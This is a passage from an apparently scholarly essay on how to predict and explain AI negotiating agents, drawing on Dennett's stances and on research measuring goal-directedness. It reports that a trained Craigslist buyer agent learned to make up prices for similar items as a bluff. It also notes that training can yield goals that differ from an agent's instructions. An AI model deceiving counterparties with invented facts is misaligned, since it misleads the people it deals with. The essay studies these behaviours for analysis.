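| Job interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

The prompt alone made the model worse in every game. Training on the reasoning did better than action-only training in every game, but more than half the total gain came from Craigslist, where the agents haggle over the price of second-hand goods. The gain averaged 0.025 in the other three games. The control examples contained no reasoning, so some of the benefit may have come from reasoning in general rather than from thinking about the other side.

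Predicting the other side's next action was more useful than identifying its preferences. Before training, the model already identified preferences 62% of the time but predicted the next action only about 54% of the time. Training raised accuracy about actions by roughly 30 percentage points and accuracy about preferences by less than 10. Across the trained models, those that predicted actions better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences made little difference. The informed sellers in the car negotiations fit this pattern, since they knew what the buyer wanted but didn't use it to plan several moves ahead. These results favour the predictive view over the intentional one, though accuracy about preferences may have varied too little among the trained models for an effect to show.

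The same paper has evidence for the learning view. When Hua and colleagues trained the model for good results, without teaching it to reason about the other side, it averaged about 0.58 in the same four games, slightly more than with the theory-of-mind examples. But on Craigslist, training for results alone failed at first. The untrained buyer hardly ever opened with an offer below its target price, so it couldn't learn that low offers lead to better deals. It first had to learn to make such offers from examples.

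The trained buyer bargained much harder. In one case the seller listed an item at 275 dollars and the buyer's target was 209. The untrained buyer opened at 209 and paid 275, while the trained buyer opened at 150, turned down 250 and paid 190. The trained buyer also learned to support its offers by mentioning what similar items cost elsewhere. The simulation contained no such prices, so the buyer made some of them up. It learned this bluff from ordinary training on examples, without being taught what the seller might believe.

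## Which vocabulary predicts and explains AI agents best?

When the trained Craigslist buyer made up prices for similar items, a seller can say that it was bluffing, and its developers can say that training made such messages more likely. A seller who thinks the buyer is bluffing will expect it to pay more if pressed, but a developer who knows how it was trained may expect it to keep quoting made-up prices even when they no longer help.

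### Three stances on one negotiator

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. The physical stance is to work out what the hardware will do from its present state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but involves far too many variables, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as an unplugged computer. The design stance is to follow the program and assume that every part does its job. The intentional stance is to ascribe information and goals to the computer and predict that it will make the most rational move given them.

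When Dennett wrote, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent therefore did best to treat the computer as a rational player. An engineer improving the program would use the design stance, and a repairman would use the physical stance. Dennett did not say that the computer really had beliefs. Calling them "belief-analogues" would give the same predictions.

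In the catering case, the customer is the opponent and the developer is the engineer. The learning view's vocabulary comes closest to the design stance, although nobody wrote the supplier's network the way a programmer writes a chess program. Its developer knows the weights (the network's parameters), the training data and the loss function. Each stance is useful for different forecasts:

| | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
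|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a changed offer | Far too much to calculate | Exact probabilities, for someone with the weights and the full input | Good, if the goal and costs are known |
| Failure after retraining | Hardware faults only | Often foreseeable from the new reward | Hard to foresee |
| Response to a new partner | Far too much to calculate | Depends on whether training included similar partners | Good, if the agent adapts sensibly |

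Suppose the customer raises its offer from 9 to 10 dollars and promises to pay early. If the supplier has costs of 8.50 dollars and needs the cash, the intentional stance predicts that it will accept. A developer could run a copy of the network and get the exact probability of every reply, but only by giving the copy the supplier's private instructions and figures.

Now suppose the developer retrains the agent and rewards it for every signed contract, whether or not the contract makes money. Someone who knows the new reward can expect the agent to start selling below cost, but a customer who still thinks it wants a profit will be surprised. The customer can then ascribe a different goal to it. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, people routinely revise what they think the other party knows or wants before they question its rationality. This revision lets the customer keep using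 the stance, but it doesn't help them predict the change in advance.

The intentional stance can also mislead us about how agents will behave with new partners. Matiisen and colleagues' agents had mostly learned the habits of their usual partners, so they did not reliably go to whichever landmark a new partner left free, though the intentional stance suggests they would. Someone who knew that they had always trained in the same roles could have predicted this.

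### Predicting more for less

On this view, ascribing beliefs and goals is justified when it predicts more with less. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks what such descriptions add. A single mechanism explains why a thermostat closed a switch just as well as saying that it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought the switch would help. But an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiological account probably wouldn't show that what these behaviors have in common is the goal of finding food.

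By this test, a supplier's agent that always asks for one dollar more than its costs is like the thermostat. An agent that lowers its price for one customer, changes the menu for another and offers later delivery to a third is more like the animal, because "it wants to keep its customers" connects actions that otherwise look unrelated.

We can measure "more for less" with a standard from *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026). A theory deserves belief only if the data it accounts for contain more information than the theory itself. Suppose the supplier's agent has answered 200 offers with yes or no. If the two answers are equally likely, recording them takes 200 bits. If the rule "it accepts if it will make at least a dollar per meal" is right 95% of the time, recording the answers given the rule takes about 57 bits, which saves 143. If stating the rule takes 50 bits, the net saving is 93 bits.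 A network with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 64 billion bits, and even perfect predictions of these answers would save only 200.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the weights also determine the agent's reply to every other message it could receive. And a developer who has the weights file doesn't need to guess them. The customer doesn't have the file, but it can work out the short rule from the agent's answers.

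### What the training description covers

The training description has three advantages. It is exact, because the weights and the input fix the probability of every output. It doesn't assume any goals. It also covers failures that no rational agent would show. For example, when Mike Lewis and colleagues trained negotiators to score points, the agents' English deteriorated. A developer could have expected this because the reward didn't require good English, but it would have been hard to predict from a theory of what the agents wanted.

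*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar oddity. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. When the grid contained a locked door, the model fetched the key and opened the door every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A rational agent that wanted only to reach the goal would have ignored the key. The model plausibly went for it because keys usually matter in the text it learned from. An AI negotiator might likewise hold out for a cancellation clause its company doesn't need, because negotiators usually want one.

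But a counterparty can't predict what the agent will offer tomorrow from its weights and loss alone. It would also need the agent's instructions, the private figures and the messages still to come, and a customer usually has none of these. The customer can often guess, though, that the supplier has to sell tonight.

The argument that the training description is exact therefore applies mainly to the agent's owner. Even the owner can get an exact forecast only for inputs that can be specified in advance. To summarise how the agent will behave across thousands of possible conversations, the owner needs a shorter description, which might well mention goals.

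### Is there a theory of a neural network?

Worden argues that no such shorter theory of a network's workings is possible. Suppose a program multiplies by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are right. We trust a pocket calculator because we can prove, from a simple theory of how it works, that it multiplies any two numbers correctly. In Worden's view, a neural network is like the table. The only theory of it is a list of billions of connection weights, which we can use only by running the network on one input at a time. A small change in the input could change the output completely.

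Interpretability research has found more order inside networks than this argument implies. Arghal and colleagues cite 2023 experiments on a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board that affected its moves, and Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a simple linear probe could read it. Prakash and colleagues' account of how a model tracks a character's beliefs is also a theory far shorter than the list of the model's weights. It correctly predicted that when they combined two stories, the model would give an answer that was wrong in both.

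These theories cover small parts of what a network does, and none of them proves that the network will behave well on every input. Worden is mainly concerned with that kind of proof, which safety engineers would want before they let a network control something dangerous. The experiments don't resolve that concern, but they count against the stronger claim that a tractable theory is impossible in principle, because a partial theory can predict new cases without covering all of them.

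Worden also calls the intentional stance towards language models a false assumption, on the grounds that nothing happens inside them except digital electronics. This is a fair warning to users who think a chatbot has feelings, but a weaker objection to Dennett, who recommended the stance as a method of prediction. A chess computer is also only electronics, but its opponent can still usefully predict that it will make a good move.

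### Where the goals come from

Ngo argues that the intentional stance makes useful predictions only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We know a good deal about the goals of people and animals, because they need food and safety. Dennett relied on this knowledge when he imagined explorers on a distant planet working out what its creatures want from what they need to survive and reproduce. Ngo doubts that we know anything comparable about a network with a trillion parameters. We also cannot infer the network's goals from its behaviour alone, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome.

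The objection has less force for a purchasing agent in familiar situations. Its instructions state a goal, and it learned from human text what buyers usually want. A seller can use this to guess what the agent wants, then correct the guess after a few offers. The objection has more force when training has produced a goal that differs from the instructions, since the difference may not show until the agent faces an unfamiliar situation. A good record of intentional predictions is then weak evidence that the next ones will be right. Ngo prefers to define goal-directedness by what happens inside a system, for instance whether it considers long plans and chooses between them by their consequences.

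### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to quantify Dennett's idea. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system is better described as an agent with goals than as a device. They tested the method only on small grids, as Xu and Rivera note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024).

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a more general measure. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs one way or the other. The calculation goes as follows:

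1. Choose a goal the mouse might have, such as getting the cheese.
2. For every possible level of success, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, find the most random behaviour that achieves it.
3. Take whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Score its predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to the mouse's moves, and subtract the score for guessing at random.

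If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum, and a mouse that runs at random has 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts the mouse's moves perfectly.

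Success at an easy goal is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing it. In a grid experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the goal-directedness score of the best possible policy fell. Similarly, if a supplier would make money at any price the customer might offer, the supplier's acceptance of an offer is weak evidence that it wants a profit.

The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation counts as perfectly directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces would therefore reveal little. For a negotiator, the researcher would have to choose an outcome such as the final price, and the score could be misleadingly low if the agent was pursuing something else,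 such as a long contract. The measure also covers only the situations in which researchers have tested the agent, so it doesn't address Ngo's worry about unfamiliar ones.

Other measures look inside the network. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell, from a network's internals, whether its training had used sparse or dense feedback, and took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. (A negotiator would get sparse feedback if its developer scored only the signed contract, and dense feedback if the developer scored every message.)

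Arghal and colleagues combined both approaches. They used probes to recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and found that the agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This can help distinguish an agent that doesn't want to reach the goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is. The same method might show whether a supplier agent turned down a good offer in a negotiation because it didn't want the contract or because it was wrong about its costs.

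Their test was much easier than a negotiation, though. The agent was alone, its prompt stated the goal, and it could see the whole grid, whereas negotiators almost never see everything that matters. Arghal and colleagues chose a fully visible grid partly because language models, including the leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of it.

### A critique of both kinds of measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its objections is that goals have no definite level of specificity. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all three.

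Their example of two mice matters more for cooperation. MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats everything outside the mouse as a fixed environment. Suppose two mice are racing for the cheese, and the first sees the second move away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse must work out the second's strategy, which may depend on the first's. Rajcic and Søgaard note that game theory can handle such cases, but that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Similarly, a supplier that refuses a profitable offer may be holding out for more or may have miscalculated. A measure that looked only at the refusal would count it as evidence against a profit goal in either case.

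A researcher could get around this by holding the customer's policy fixed and treating the customer as part of the environment. But the resulting score would apply only to that customer.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside networks, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because the classifier had to compare the raw weights of many separately trained networks. Arghal and colleagues probed the activations of a single network as it ran, where the same information is more likely to appear in the same form each time.

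Much of the critique is compatible with Dennett's view. He said from the start that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, and later added that how well the predictions turn out is objective. Two researchers who choose the same goal, environment and measure will get the same 0.19 for the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations. Simulation is probably the better test for a company about to trust an agent with its contracts, although it too covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

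### Using several vocabularies at once

If each vocabulary is good for different forecasts, researchers could keep them all. The AI safety researcher Roman Leventov argues for this in *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*. In Leventov's view, no discipline gives the "primary" account of an AI system, and competing theories of cognition are all wrong but mostly useful, so researchers should apply several to the same system and compare their predictions. Leventov would connect the disciplines by levels of abstraction. General theories, such as those of intelligence or evolution, apply to both people and machines, and more specific empirical fields, such as psychology and biology, ground and check them. For negotiators, a general theory of bargaining would have to fit the results of experiments in which particular language models bargain.

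Leventov also wants researchers to consider how mature a theory is and whether it would convince leading AI scientists. That may be sensible advice for a research community that has to divide its effort, but a theory's appeal to leading scientists doesn't make it any better at predicting an agent.

Researchers at Equilibria Network have proposed a "phylogeny of agents", a family tree of the ways in which different fields describe agents. In their opening example, an economist may see an ant colony as a market, where strong scent trails work like high prices and attract more workers. A biologist may see a single organism, and a cognitive scientist may see a system that processes information. A company run entirely by AI agents could likewise be described as a market, a predictor or a utility maximiser. The researchers want to trace how each description developed to solve a particular field's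 problems, in the hope that descriptions with common mathematical ancestors will be easier to combine.

Pluralism answers the question when the descriptions are used to predict different things. Dennett's opponent, engineer and repairman don't have to settle which stance is right for this reason. But two descriptions can also give different predictions about the same thing. Suppose the AI company has promised a delivery and then gets a better offer for the same food. If we describe the company as a utility maximiser, we predict that it will break the promise if doing so increases its utility. If we describe it as a market, it may keep the promise because the agent in charge of deliveries outbids the one in charge of sales. The customer needs a single forecast, and can't get it from knowing how the two descriptions are related.

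The customer could record how often each description has been right and trust it accordingly, much as a Bayesian player weights its hypotheses about a co-player. Pluralism with such a scoring rule gives an answer, though the answer depends on the type of agent and question. Neither proposal includes one. The scores would also come from past cases, so they would be least reliable for a retrained agent or a new kind of treaty.

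### Agents made of agents

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks that one part of the problem needs new mathematics. Companies consist of departments and states of citizens, and it can be useful to take the intentional stance towards the whole and the parts at once. Kulveit calls this hierarchical agency. Game theory usually puts all its players on one level, and the theory of mechanism design describes the institution and its members with different kinds of mathematical object. Kulveit wants a theory that uses the same kind for both and lets each level have beliefs and goals about the other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Active inference comes close, in Kulveit's view, because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs. (Ngo's coalitional agency is another attempt.)

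Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moral philosophers all knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common way to write it down. Kulveit hopes for a similar formalism now but has not produced one.

Suppose a supplier's customer is a company with one AI agent that negotiates and another that pays the bills. The negotiator promises to pay on Friday, but the other agent's instructions are to hold all payments until the end of the month. Both agents' instructions are clear, but there is no accepted theory for deriving the company's goals from theirs, so the question of whether the company intends to pay on Friday has no settled answer. To predict when the payment will arrive, the supplier would do better to ask which agent controls the money.
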